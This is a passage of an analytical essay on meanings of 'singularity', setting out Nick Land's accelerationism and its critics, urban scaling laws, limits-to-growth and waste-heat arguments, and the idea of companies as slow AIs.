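The gaps between the dates are 256 years, then 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each gap is half the one before, so the series, continued forever, takes 512 years and ends in 2012. Mackay and Brassier also give 2012, in their introduction to the essays, as the year Land's feedback circuit "reaches infinite density". If every threshold marks a doubling of something, growth follows the p = 2 curve, which has the finite-time singularity that Kurzweil rejected. Land calls the curve "logistic", which normally means an S-curve, though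 he may be punning on logistics.

Historical events don't fall at intervals of exact powers of two, so Land presumably counted backwards from 2012, a year that was already the subject of prophecies because a long cycle of the Maya calendar ended in it. Half of the dates were still in the future when he wrote. The list is better evidence of the pattern he had in mind than of anything he had measured, and 2012 passed without a singularity. Tuomas finds a more ordinary forecast in the mid-1990s essays, that artificial intelligence would overtake biological intelligence within a few decades. That forecast has held up much better. The 2017 essay contains no date.

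### The argument in four steps

Without the fiction, Land's case in the 2017 essay comes to this:

1. Commerce and industry excite each other in a runaway loop.
2. The loop becomes more autonomous as it closes.
3. Anything that can consistently feed the acceleration is capital.
4. People are therefore a temporary means for a process whose only purpose is to grow.

Land writes of capital, "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He also claims that the time available for collective decisions shrinks as the process speeds up.

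The least controversial part of Land's argument is that commerce and industry help each other grow. Cheaper cloth found more buyers in the eighteenth century, and the larger market made it worthwhile to invest in better spinning machines. The claim that this growth is "runaway" needs more support. Böhm-Bawerk thought that each lengthening of roundabout production adds less output than the one before, and that people stop when the gain no longer justifies the wait. That is growth with an exponent below 1. To get from roundabout production to acceleration, Land needs a steady supply of inventions that offset the diminishing returns, and Böhm-Bawerk's theory doesn't provide one.

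Bitcoin, Land's own favourite example, combines a self-reinforcing loop with a control that limits it, like the governor on a steam engine. 421's *Nick Land* quotes a passage in which he calls the currency's protocol techonomic because people who exploit its economic opportunities automatically strengthen its technical operation. That description is accurate but incomplete. The owners of specialised computers earn new coins by keeping the ledger, a higher price attracts more computers, and more computers make the ledger harder to attack. But about every two weeks the protocol adjusts the difficulty of the work so that new entries still arrive roughly every ten minutes. Ten times as many machines therefore earn the same total number of coins.

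### What "autonomous" means

A process may be called autonomous because it keeps going without an outside push, because it has aims of its own, or because nobody can stop it. A forest fire, for example, sustains itself but has no aims, and firefighters can often put it out by cutting off its fuel. Positive feedback shows only that a process sustains itself. Land acknowledges this when he remarks that "auto-productive" repeats what "positive feedback" already means, but a few sentences later he gives the process a purpose.

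Marx's point about competition supports Land's view better than feedback alone does. Kurzweil's speech-recognition company had to improve its product every year whether or not anyone there cared about the future of intelligence. If every firm is in that position, the economy can behave as though growth were its goal even if no one in it has that goal. A single firm can't opt out of this pressure, but it doesn't follow that all firms together, or the governments that write company and patent law, are equally helpless.

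How far capital has become a self-improving loop is partly a factual question. Tuomas doesn't dismiss Land's runaway capital as pure fantasy, because machines already do much work more efficiently than people, from supermarket checkouts to sorting information online. Still, only about a quarter of world output goes into investment. People and their governments consume nearly all the rest, which is odd for a process that "grows in order to grow". Land could reply that capital has to maintain workers and customers for as long as its growth depends on them. In that case, statistics should show consumption's share falling substantially as machines replace workers, but investment's share has stayed near a quarter for decades.

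In *On Nick Land* (2017), McKenzie Wark points to property as a gap in Land's argument. Wark quotes a passage from the 1990s in which Land's artificial beings use money "irrespective of ownership". In another passage, Land expects AI to emerge as someone's property, bound by rules that keep robots obedient, so that capital restrains it as well as producing it. Wark says Land never follows this up. The omission matters for Land's conclusion because an owner can sell, idle or scrap a machine. A process that works through millions of such decisions isn't yet free of human purposes, though perhaps those of rather few people.

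### Can technology be separated from capital?

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek's *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published by Critical Legal Thinking, became the founding text of left accelerationism. They share Land's enthusiasm for technology but reject his account of what drives it. They argue that capitalism, which once unleashed technology, now holds it back through patent wars, monopolies on ideas, and endless small changes to the same consumer products. They recall that in 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a three-hour working day, and complain that work has instead spread into the rest of life.

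Williams and Srnicek accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Their distinction resembles the one in physics, where a car rounding a bend at a steady 50 kilometres an hour is accelerating because its direction changes. In their view, capitalism moves fast along a line fixed by profit, while real acceleration would be "navigational" and let people explore other directions. They would keep the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and repurpose them for common ends. They don't expect technology to do this by itself, and they call for new institutions to develop ideas, greater popular control of the media and a rebuilt working-class politics.

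In *Escape Velocities* (2013), Williams adds that Land forgot about reterritorialization. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan deregulated markets while praising Victorian family values, so the market did not dissolve old loyalties as thoroughly as Land predicted. Williams also thinks that capitalism has "run dry" as a source of novelty and now yields marginally better gadgets. That claim has held up less well than his observation about family and nation, because companies competing for profit went on to build language models.

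Land replies that the manifesto depends on "a wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He argues that anything that can consistently feed acceleration will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital", so he sees no prospect of a genuinely left-wing version gaining momentum. By 2017 he thought the movement had already dissolved back into ordinary socialist politics.

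That reply is hard to refute because it is close to a definition. Suppose a state with no private companies built AI systems that designed better AI systems, and the economy sped up. As Land uses the word, that state's machinery would be capital. He could therefore never be wrong about left accelerationism, but he would have learned nothing about who can own the machines or what they can be used for, which Williams and Srnicek wanted to know.

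If "capital" has its everyday meaning of wealth that private owners invest for profit, Land's statement is a claim that could be false. The Soviet Union industrialised very quickly from the late 1920s, causing terrible human suffering, and launched the first satellite, but its economy stagnated from the 1970s. Its early successes count against the idea that only private capital can accelerate technology, and its later stagnation supports Land's qualifier "consistently". Land mocks the manifesto as Leninism without the NEP, the New Economic Policy of the 1920s, under which Lenin let private trade return to rescue a collapsing economy.

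The gibe is partly justified, because a profitable firm can pay for its next machine out of the proceeds of the last one, and Williams and Srnicek are vague about what would replace this mechanism. Their main example is Cybersyn, which the British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. It linked factories by telex to one mainframe computer, with software to monitor their performance, an economic simulator and an operations room. A military coup ended the project before anyone could find out whether it could run an economy well. Williams and Srnicek blame political and technological constraints for its failure and for that of similar Soviet experiments. They may be right, but they still have no example of such a system working.

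Some on the left equate acceleration with capital, as Land does, but draw the opposite lesson. According to *Critique of Accelerationism*, the Italian theorist Franco Berardi holds that acceleration as such only makes capital more powerful. On this view, the manifesto is wrong to endorse acceleration at all. Berardi instead recommends ironic detachment, art and a kind of therapy.

History supports a weaker claim than Land's. Every long period of rapid technological growth so far has involved markets, but with very different amounts of public ownership, taxation and planning. Technology and capital may be strongly connected without being the same thing.

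### Reasons, selection and human agency

The critic Benjamin Noys coined the name accelerationism as a criticism. As Williams quotes him, accelerationists take Marx's remark that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself, and conclude that we should crash through the barrier by making capitalism more extreme. Noys calls this "the worse the better". The phrase fits a revolutionary who expects something better after capitalism, but it fits the later Land less well. In 2017 Land denied any difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it, on the grounds that capitalism consists of destroying and replacing its own arrangements. If so, intensifying capitalism leads to nothing beyond it, and people have nothing to hope for in return for what they endure.

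Brassier's objection, which Williams also reports, is to Land's treatment of thinking as one more thing that matter does. If nothing distinguishes a thought from any other event, Brassier argues, then in some sense everything thinks, and there is no difference between a valid inference and an invalid one. Land's theory would be a stimulant that capital happened to produce, and he couldn't claim it was true. This objection damages the essays of the 1990s, in which Land sometimes seems happy to accept the consequence, more than it damages his economics. Brains are physical and people still reason well or badly with them, so someone could keep Land's account of the feedback loop and reject his account of thought.

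Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, has made two quite different objections. The older one, again in Williams's account, draws on Giuseppe Longo's work. Computers work in discrete steps and round off their measurements, whereas natural processes are continuous. In a complex system, small rounding errors grow large. Negarestani infers that computation can't drive the runaway Land describes. This seems weak, because although rounding errors limit how far ahead a computer can forecast the weather, a machine doesn't need to copy nature exactly to design a better chip.

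Negarestani later makes a more serious objection in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), that Land substitutes inevitability for reasons. On his reading, Land assumes that whatever survives competition deserves to survive, and treats objections as symptoms of panic that need no answer. Negarestani replies that selection always takes place in some environment, and that people make and remake many of these environments. A market with strict antitrust law, for example, rewards different firms from a market without it. He says it is a category mistake to treat the outcome of one set of rules as the verdict of reality.

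Land can partly defend himself by pointing out that he describes the process as nihilistic, with no meaning beyond its own growth, which is not the same as saying that it deserves to win. But he also writes that the process "is not to be critiqued" because it already is the critique, and elsewhere he treats intelligence as its own justification. In those places he goes from saying what will happen to saying what should, and the feedback loop does not justify that step. Even if the loop were unstoppable, we would still have reason to ask whether it was harmful.

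The conclusion that people are temporary also requires machines to replace them as workers, customers and owners, a premise Land doesn't argue for in 2017. The line from *Meltdown* that critics quote most often, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", states the result without explaining these replacements. One could happen without the others. Retired people, for instance, no longer work, but they still own shares and buy things.

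### The time left to decide

Land's 2017 essay begins with perhaps his most original claim, that the time available for making decisions is shrinking. He says we tend to assume that if there was once time to think, there always will be. He suspects that public debate about acceleration has started "just in time to be too late", because institutions can no longer act quickly enough to affect events. He expects people to react first by saying that something must be done, and the accelerationist reply is to ask why they are only saying so now.

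The dates in *Meltdown* illustrate the mechanism. A parliament that needs four years to pass a law could have passed 32 between 1756 and 1884, but not even one between 2008 and 2010. Decision time shrinks like this only if doubling times shrink. Under steady exponential growth, a parliament has the same amount of time to deal with each doubling, although each doubling adds more in absolute terms. The claim about decision time therefore depends on the claim that growth is faster than exponential.

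People can prepare for even a very fast process by making decisions in advance. On 6 May 2010 trading programs helped to push US share prices down by several per cent and then up again within minutes, before any committee could have met. Within weeks regulators had approved rules that automatically halt trading in a share whose price moves too sharply, so they didn't need to react as fast as the programs traded. This worked because the crash did limited damage and regulators could learn from it. If a process did irreversible damage the first time, they would have to foresee the problem, which is much harder.

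Decisions can also be slow for reasons other than the speed of change. Governments have known about global warming for decades but have struggled to act because they disagree over who should pay. Land doesn't distinguish between having too little time and using it poorly, and only the first supports his picture of a closing horizon.

Tuomas thinks Land overlooks climate change, the other side of acceleration. Computers need electricity and cooling, and for now they also need people to run them, who need harvests. If climate damage rises with output, it adds negative feedback to the loop, like the crowding term in Ord's equation. Land's outcome would still be possible. The same loop between sales and better production has made solar panels very cheap, and the economy might outgrow its dependence on fossil fuels before the damage becomes severe. But the outcome would then depend on which happens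 first, while Land presents it as settled.

### The Dark Enlightenment and Silicon Valley

Land at first opposed capital. Tuomas points to a 1988 essay in which Land encouraged a feminist revolt against it, and dates the change to his reading of Deleuze and Guattari in the early 1990s. Land resigned from Warwick in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai. In 2012 he published *The Dark Enlightenment*, a long essay that gave its name to a movement also known as neoreaction. Its followers reject liberal democracy and equality, and some want to run states like companies. e-flux's *Notes on Blacceleration* describes Land as one of the movement's leading thinkers, together with the programmer Curtis Yarvin, whose pen name is Mencius Moldbug.

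Tuomas counts this as a turn to the authoritarian far right, though he finds capital at the centre of Land's work both before and after it. Brassier was scathing about Land's move from declaring politics dead to what Brassier saw as old-fashioned reaction. Land's position is also in tension with itself, because if capital will escape human control whatever anyone does, it shouldn't need a sympathetic form of government.

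Land's readers were mostly artists, musicians and theorists until 2025, when journalists took an interest in him. Spike Art Magazine noted long articles in *Compact* and the *Financial Times*, another in *Tablet* that called him "the most important name in Silicon Valley you've never heard of", and a discussion of the Warwick group by the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona warned readers that they ignore Land at their peril. The Paris End describes Vincent Lê's *Unknown Lands*, mostly written in 2017 and 2018, as the first book-length appraisal of Land's ideas.

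In Silicon Valley, Land is "almost a mythic figure", according to Sobchak (*In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*), and the investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint". It is unclear how much of his theory his admirers there accept. An investor can take from Land the idea that technology and markets form a single process and that regulation only slows it. But Land also argues that the people who own capital are as temporary as everyone else, which is less flattering to investors.

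## Singularity among critics of runaway growth

Critics of growth also speak of a singularity, but they mean different things by it. The physicist Geoffrey West uses the word for a date by which growth has to break down. The statistician Cosma Shalizi applies it to the industrial revolution, so for him it has already happened. Andrew Davis, writing in the journal *Culture Machine*, treats it as a story that makes the plans of technology companies look inevitable. Ecological economists mostly don't use the word, and argue that growth does harm long before it breaks down.

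### Cities and the innovation treadmill

West's version began with statistics on cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, a group that included West, compared larger and smaller cities within the United States, China and several European countries. They described each quantity Y as a power of the population N:

Y = Y₀N^β

If β is roughly 1, as it is for homes and jobs, a city twice the size has roughly twice as many. Road surface and petrol stations have exponents near 0.8, so larger cities have less of each per resident. Wages, patents, serious crimes and new AIDS cases have exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3. At an exponent of 1.15, output and crime per head both rise by 11 per cent whenever the population doubles.

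To get from this comparison to a theory of growth, the group supposed that a city spends resources R a year on maintaining each resident and E on adding a new one. Whatever it produces beyond maintenance goes into growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

This is the equation kA^p with a term for upkeep, and β corresponds to p. If β is below 1, a city levels off at a fixed size, as an animal does. If β is above 1, a city that starts above a threshold size grows to infinity in a finite time, and one that starts below it shrinks. Above the threshold, cities that start larger reach the singularity sooner. When β is 1.15 and both cities start far above the threshold, one that starts ten times as large as the other takes about 30 per cent less time.

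No city has infinitely many people, so Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that resources run out first and growth ends in stagnation or collapse, unless a major innovation changes the conditions. A new cycle then starts from a larger population, so the next innovation has to come sooner. *War* (2014), which applies the idea to conflict between states, quotes the group's phrase for such a restart, a "reset of the singularity". In a talk reported by the Santa Fe Institute, where he works, West said that people would therefore eventually need something like an industrial revolution every year, which he considers impossible. Hinssen (2026), in *The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies*, introduces a recent interview with West by suggesting that civilisation may be approaching its breaking point.

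Innovations have to come ever faster only if each one leaves the growth constants about where they were, and the equation doesn't determine whether it does. An innovation that only makes residents more productive raises Y₀ and brings the singularity closer. One that increases the resources needed to add a resident raises E and delays it. Long schooling and contraception have had roughly this effect, since rich cities now turn little of their extra output into extra people.

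The exponent is also less secure than it looks. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, reanalysed the output of 366 US metropolitan areas. He found nearly the same exponent, 1.12, and his curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in total output. But total output depends mainly on population, and he calculated that the same method would account for 94 per cent even if size had no effect on output per head. For output per head, the power law accounts for only 24 per cent of the variation. A logarithmic curve, on which the gains from size keep slowing, accounts for 23 per cent, and an S-curve, on which they stop, accounts for 26 per cent. When he allowed for the share of four specialist industries, such as finance and professional services, in the 133 cities with complete figures, the effect of size disappeared.

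The three curves imply very different futures. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013), which Bettencourt wrote with Lobo and Hyejin Youn, shows that the logarithmic curve produces no finite-time singularity, only an exponential of an exponential, like Ord's A log A. On Shalizi's S-curve, growth would settle into an ordinary exponential. Data from American cities can't show which curve is right. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn replied to Shalizi, in a passage quoted in *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024), that the alternatives fit "well (but not better)". That is a fair defence of the power law as a description, but a forecast of collapse needs it to hold far beyond the data. The mathematics gives them a better answer, because growth also reaches any chosen rate in finite time under the logarithmic curve, and sooner for a larger city, so the treadmill would remain even without the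 singularity.

Comparing cities in a single year may also be a poor guide to how one city changes as it grows. *Scaling trajectories of cities*, a study of Sweden, found that a doubling of a city's population over time was associated with a 9.4 per cent rise in average wages, while average wages were 3.9 per cent higher in a city twice the size of another. The larger effect over time strengthens West's case, though the result was not robust for areas with fewer than 75,000 inhabitants.

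Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett extended the argument to whole civilisations in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022), and suggested it might explain why nobody has detected one on another planet. A published comment, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, objects that growth curves for wages or patents in cities don't add up to a curve for a civilisation, and that the collapses Wong and Bartlett cite were mostly local.

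### Limits without a singularity

Exponential growth, which has a growth exponent of exactly 1, never reaches infinity at a finite date, but it can still hit a limit. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows, Randers and Behrens, 1972) gives the example of a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. On day 29 it covers half the pond, and the owner has one day left.

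World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in how people behaved, industry had to put more and more of its capital into extracting poorer ores and fuels. Investment could no longer replace worn-out capital, so the capital stock shrank, and food production and population fell before 2100. Doubling the available resources did not prevent collapse, because pollution rose until it damaged food production. Delays made the model overshoot its limits instead of levelling off. Pollution harms people years after a factory releases it, and a population keeps growing for decades after families become smaller.

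Economists objected that this kind of model had no prices. In a market, when copper becomes scarce its price rises, so buyers use less of it and inventors look for substitutes, such as the glass fibre that telephone companies adopted. William Nordhaus raised this objection to World3's predecessor in 1973, and added that the model allowed for hardly any technical progress. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared World3's scenarios with the historical record. Two fitted best, one that ends in collapse and one in which technology prevents it. These had barely diverged by then, so her comparison couldn't distinguish between them.

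Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-American economist, based his case against runaway growth on physics. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) he described the economy as a process that takes in concentrated energy and ordered materials and gives back heat and scattered waste. The energy in a lump of coal still exists after the coal burns, but nobody can run an engine on it a second time. His student Herman Daly concluded in *Steady-State Economics* (1977) that a society should hold its stock of people and goods constant, keep the flow of energy and materials as small as it can, and seek improvement in quality and knowledge.

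Georgescu-Roegen thought that even Daly's steady state couldn't last, because materials scatter beyond recovery. That seems too strong. The Sun keeps supplying the Earth with energy, and with enough energy people can gather scattered materials again, though the amount needed may be absurdly large. The laws of physics limit how much energy and material an economy can process, but it is much less clear whether they limit the value people get from that energy and material.

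### Industrial capitalism as the singularity

Shalizi (2010) had already used the word differently in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. He wrote that "The Singularity has happened", that people call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. In his view, it included the changes futurists expect: exponential but unpredictable technology, a disorienting change in how people live and think, the end of old constraints of distance and time, and a fusion of people with machines. He also counted markets and public and private bureaucracies as the vast inhuman systems that process information and control behaviour.

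Shalizi's version is more persuasive than Land's because it doesn't depend on capital having desires. He says these networks have a "drive" to expand, but only for lack of a better word. He considers "agenda" and "purpose" too human for systems that calculate ceaselessly but aren't intelligent in the way people are.

Shalizi's claim works best with Vinge's meaning of "singularity", since hardly anyone in 1750 could have foreseen the world of 1918. The economic historian DeLong, who reprints Shalizi's post, treats the years from 1750 to 1870 as opening up the possibilities of the modern world. The claim fails as a claim about growth, because British output grew by only about 2 per cent a year for most of the nineteenth century.

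Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, denies that any past transition was a strict singularity, since new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. But that can take decades. The first British factory act with real inspectors dates from 1833, about sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mills. It came too late to help the children who had worked in those early mills, although later generations lived much longer and richer lives. Shalizi could add that factory inspectors belong to a bureaucracy, one of the systems on his list. Still, a bureaucracy that shortens children's working day is evidence that people can direct such systems.

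The novelist Charles Stross called companies slow AIs in *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2017. A company takes in information, follows rules, outlives its staff and pursues a goal that none of them has to share, but it works only at the speed of meetings and memos. Stross compared it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into more of them. A company pursues profit instead of paperclips.

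In the same month Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* in BuzzFeed News. He started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and eventually covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to ask whether its goal makes sense. The people in a company have insight, but the market seldom rewards them for using it. He suspected that technology executives imagine a ruthless superintelligence because their own companies behave that way. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* agrees that the paperclip story works better as a criticism of profit maximisation than as a warning about machines.

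Stross and Chiang describe harm that comes from companies doing what their owners set them up to do, which is what "pernicious" means here. Neither relies on a growth curve. The comparison with AI has limits, because a company depends on employees who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, and a court can dissolve it.

Even if Chiang is right about where the fear comes from, it may still be justified. If organisations full of people with insight still pursue profit past the point of harm, software without such people ought to worry us more. In 2018 the ecologist Salvador Pueyo combined the worries about profit-seeking and AI when he warned of superintelligence emerging under market competition. *The Singularity Prophets* dismissed superintelligence partly on the authority of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who then thought it a minor concern. By 2025 Bengio was warning that superintelligent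 agents could be catastrophic.

### The singularity as a corporate story

In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) is mainly concerned with who benefits from the prediction. He starts from the premise that people always create technology for a purpose. Futurists and technology companies nevertheless describe general AI as a stage of evolution that nobody directs, which hides who bears its burdens and who gains. Meanwhile, more and more of social life runs through the companies' systems. Davis calls the result corporate sovereignty, in which corporations become the final authority over how people live, without answering to voters.

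Davis takes part of this argument from Joshua Barkan, who argues that states gave corporations the rights of citizens without the responsibilities. He adds that companies may one day operate entirely outside the state, and mentions the investor Peter Thiel's enthusiasm for artificial islands outside any country's territory.

Davis is right that Kurzweil doesn't say who would get to merge with the machines. He is less convincing when he says that a desire for immortality is the guiding principle of corporate AI development. Some executives do pay for research into ageing, but ordinary profit explains most of what their companies build. Nor does having an interest in a prediction make it false. An oil company has an interest in predicting that demand for oil will rise, and the prediction may still be correct. Critics still have to check such predictions against the evidence. Davis's main evidence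 is that forecasts of human-level AI had failed repeatedly since the 1940s, which was a reasonable ground for doubt in 2021 but is a weaker one now.

His argument is stronger as a claim about the effect of the belief. Investors who think that general AI is inevitable will pay for chips and researchers, which makes it more likely to arrive. The belief then becomes part of the positive feedback between technology and capital. Moore's law held partly because people expected it to and invested accordingly.

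In *The Technological Singularity*, a thesis on science fiction, Stephens (2015) also reads the Singularity as a projection of late capitalism, with the financial derivative as its inhuman agent. He notes, however, that it resembles classical Marxism too, in which history moves towards a known end. Corporate interest may explain why executives repeat the story, but it can't be the whole reason the story exists, since revolutionaries have told a very similar one.

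### Growth as the wrong goal

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, by Daniel O'Neill and four colleagues, applies the ecological criticism of growth to AI. In AI research, the alignment problem is the difficulty of making systems act as people intend. O'Neill and his colleagues argue that the economy has the same problem. If its goal is endless growth, the AI systems that companies develop will serve that goal, and companies racing one another will put speed before safety.

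The group belongs to the post-growth school, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. The school argues that output remains closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have what they need, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

To show how far forecasts differ, the group turned five published views of AI into paths for world output per person. The table shows those paths to 2050. The last column shows how much energy use per unit of output would have to fall to keep total energy use at its 2025 level if population stayed the same.

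| Scenario | Growth a year | Output per person in 2050 (2025 = 1) | Fall in energy per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 2.07% | 1.7 | 40% |
| Modest growth | 2.19% | 1.7 | 42% |
| Widespread adoption | 2.74% until 2035, then 2.07% | 1.8 | 44% |
| Baseline AGI | rising to 18% by 2045 | about 15 | 93% |
| Intelligence explosion | 15% in 2027, then 30% | about 490 | 99.8% |
| Human extinction | as baseline AGI until 2030 | 0 | – |

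Energy use per unit of output has recently fallen by between 1 and 2 per cent a year. At 1.5 per cent a year, it would fall by 31 per cent over 25 years, which isn't quite enough to keep total energy use constant even if output grows at its past rate. In the scenario where output grows by 30 per cent a year, energy use per unit would have to fall by 23 per cent every year.

The group doubts that efficiency could keep up with growth, because of the rebound effect. When a factory learns to make its product with less energy, the product gets cheaper and people buy more of it, so part or all of the saving disappears. The group therefore proposes caps on resource use, such as a limit on data centres' energy use. A cap deals with rebound directly, because any energy saved can go to other uses but the total can't exceed the limit. Taxes on environmental damage are the alternative, but they leave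 total resource use uncertain.

O'Neill's group would change the purpose of AI from optimising to satisficing, which means meeting several needs adequately instead of maximising one thing. It recommends Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a ring-shaped space between a social minimum and an ecological maximum, as a guide. The group would treat AI as a commons, move the leading laboratories out of profit-seeking ownership, and favour specialised tools over agents that act on their own. It prefers a job guarantee to a basic income alone, because people need purpose as well as money.

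Satisficing is less safe than it sounds. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with the modest goal of making a million paperclips could never be certain it had made them, and might use enormous resources on checking. The argument that AI will inherit the goal of growth is also incomplete, because companies train language models to do tasks that customers pay for, not to raise GDP. The pressure to grow comes from investors and competitors. Changing who owns a company might well ease that pressure, but it wouldn't determine what the AI does.

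The group's claim that AI now threatens fulfilling work needs a similar qualification. Across 417 occupations, the jobs that looked easiest to automate in 2013 were the less satisfying ones. A 2023 estimate slightly reversed that relationship, but the new one accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation. The data support only the weaker claim that dull jobs are no longer the main ones at risk.

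O'Neill and his colleagues also suggest that general AI could solve the computing problem that has always troubled economic planning, and make a more democratic socialism workable. Even with enough computing power, though, a planner would still have to find out what people want, and factory managers would still have reasons to exaggerate what they need.

### Waste heat

In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy asked how long energy use could grow by 2.3 per cent a year, a rate he chose because it multiplies use by ten each century. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get warmer to radiate more. Murphy calculated that, at this growth rate, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years, even without greenhouse gases from fuel.

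His constants hold up. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 million million watts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun. After 400 years of growth at 2.3 per cent, energy use is 8,900 times as large and adds about 350 watts. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if today's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) rises in proportion, it becomes

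288 × ((240 + 350)/240)^(1/4) ≈ 361 kelvin

That is about 87°C, and reaching 100°C takes roughly ten more years. People would be in serious trouble much earlier. A hundredfold rise in energy use adds 4 watts per square metre, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which warms the planet by around 3°C.

| Energy use compared with today | Added heat per square metre | Reached at 2.3% a year | Reached at 30% a year |
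|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 watts | 203 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 times | 39 watts | 304 years | 26 years |
| 11,000 times (boiling) | 430 watts | 409 years | 35 years |

The oceans would therefore boil after 400 years, and the heat would become intolerable about a century sooner. If output and energy use both grew by 30 per cent a year, both times would be shorter by a factor of more than eleven, and the oceans would boil after 35 years. Energy use doesn't have to grow as fast as output, but ordinary gains in efficiency make little difference. If energy per unit of output fell by 2 per cent a year, the oceans would boil after 38 years.

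The argument applies less to solar power, because panels mostly capture energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. But the Earth absorbs only about 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people now use, and energy use growing 30 per cent a year would reach that limit in 33 years. Industry in space could grow beyond it.

By Murphy's calculation, therefore, explosive growth in energy use on Earth could not last more than a few decades. At 30 per cent a year, the economy could still become fifty times as large in the first decade and a half, before waste heat mattered much. The damage in that period would depend on where the energy came from.

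### Output without resources

The ecological argument depends on the premise that output can't grow for long without using more resources. Economists call it relative decoupling when resource use or emissions grow more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling when they fall while output grows.

Absolute decoupling does happen for carbon dioxide, but it has been slow. Jefim Vogel, one of O'Neill's co-authors, and Jason Hickel examined 36 high-income countries in 2023 and found that 11 had achieved it between 2013 and 2019, even counting the emissions from making imported goods. The Global Carbon Project reported in 2025 that 35 countries had cut emissions over the previous decade while their economies grew, although it counted only emissions within each country's borders. Vogel and Hickel calculated that their 11 countries would need more than 220 years on average, at the pace they had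 achieved, to cut emissions by 95 per cent.

The trend in material use looks worse. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the world extracted 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and about 107 billion in 2024. Economic output grew roughly fivefold in that time, so the decoupling was only relative, meaning that extraction grew more slowly than output but still rose. In 2020 Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed more than 800 studies and found that relative decoupling was common for materials and emissions but absolute decoupling was rare.

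Growth is easier to decouple from carbon than from energy, because a country can replace a coal plant with a wind farm and get the same electricity, but nothing replaces energy in general. The evidence shows that nobody should count on absolute decoupling from materials happening by itself. It may still be possible, since few governments have seriously tried to cap or tax material use.

AI is an example of relative decoupling. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the energy efficiency of the leading AI chips doubled about every 23 months, while the computing used to train the largest models doubled every 5.3 months. These rates imply that the energy used for the largest training runs doubled about every seven months.

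Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. Its central projection for 2030 was 945 terawatt-hours, a little under 3 per cent, which means growth of about 15 per cent a year. That would equal about half a per cent of the world's present energy use. Data centres can severely strain the electricity supply in particular places, such as Ireland, where they already use more than a fifth of the electricity. For the planet, the growth that AI might cause in the rest of the economy matters far more than its own power consumption.

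Defenders of growth reply that GDP measures the value of output, not its physical quantity. For example, a factory can switch to making a better medicine without using more energy. Robert Solow, the economist who founded modern growth theory, said in 1974 that if people could easily substitute other things for natural resources, the world could in effect do without them. Daly answered that this was like baking a cake with a cook and a kitchen but no ingredients. Skill can improve what is made from the same materials, but at some point meeting people's basic needs takes more materials.

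Murphy argues that growth in value must stop too. If the economy keeps growing while energy use stays constant, he says, energy's share of spending will shrink toward zero, and a single rich person could buy all of it. That doesn't follow, because buyers would bid up the price of anything essential and scarce, so energy's share of spending needn't fall.

The reply about value is quite strong for ordinary growth. At 2 per cent a year, an economy with constant energy use would have to get about seven times as much value from each unit of energy after a century. At 30 per cent, it would need fourteen times as much after ten years. Software, films and legal advice might improve that fast, but food, housing, heating and travel almost certainly couldn't. As everything else became cheap, people would spend a growing share of their money on these slower sectors, and measured growth would slow towards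 the rate at which they improved. The slowdown needn't involve a collapse, but it would come from people running short of things they need, and without caps it could come after the ecological damage.

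## The senses compared on hard cases

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and that the change was "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. Whether we are in the singularity depends on which sense of the word he meant. In the mathematical sense he contradicted himself, because an exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date. In Good's sense he could be right, if AI systems have begun to design better ones. In Kurzweil's sense he was wrong, because nobody has merged with a computer.

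Yudkowsky, in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained about people who mash the different ideas into "Singularity paste". He wanted a definition to come with premises and consequences. It also helps to ask what would show each idea to be wrong.

| Sense | What grows | What drives it | Date | Do people survive as agents? | What would refute it |
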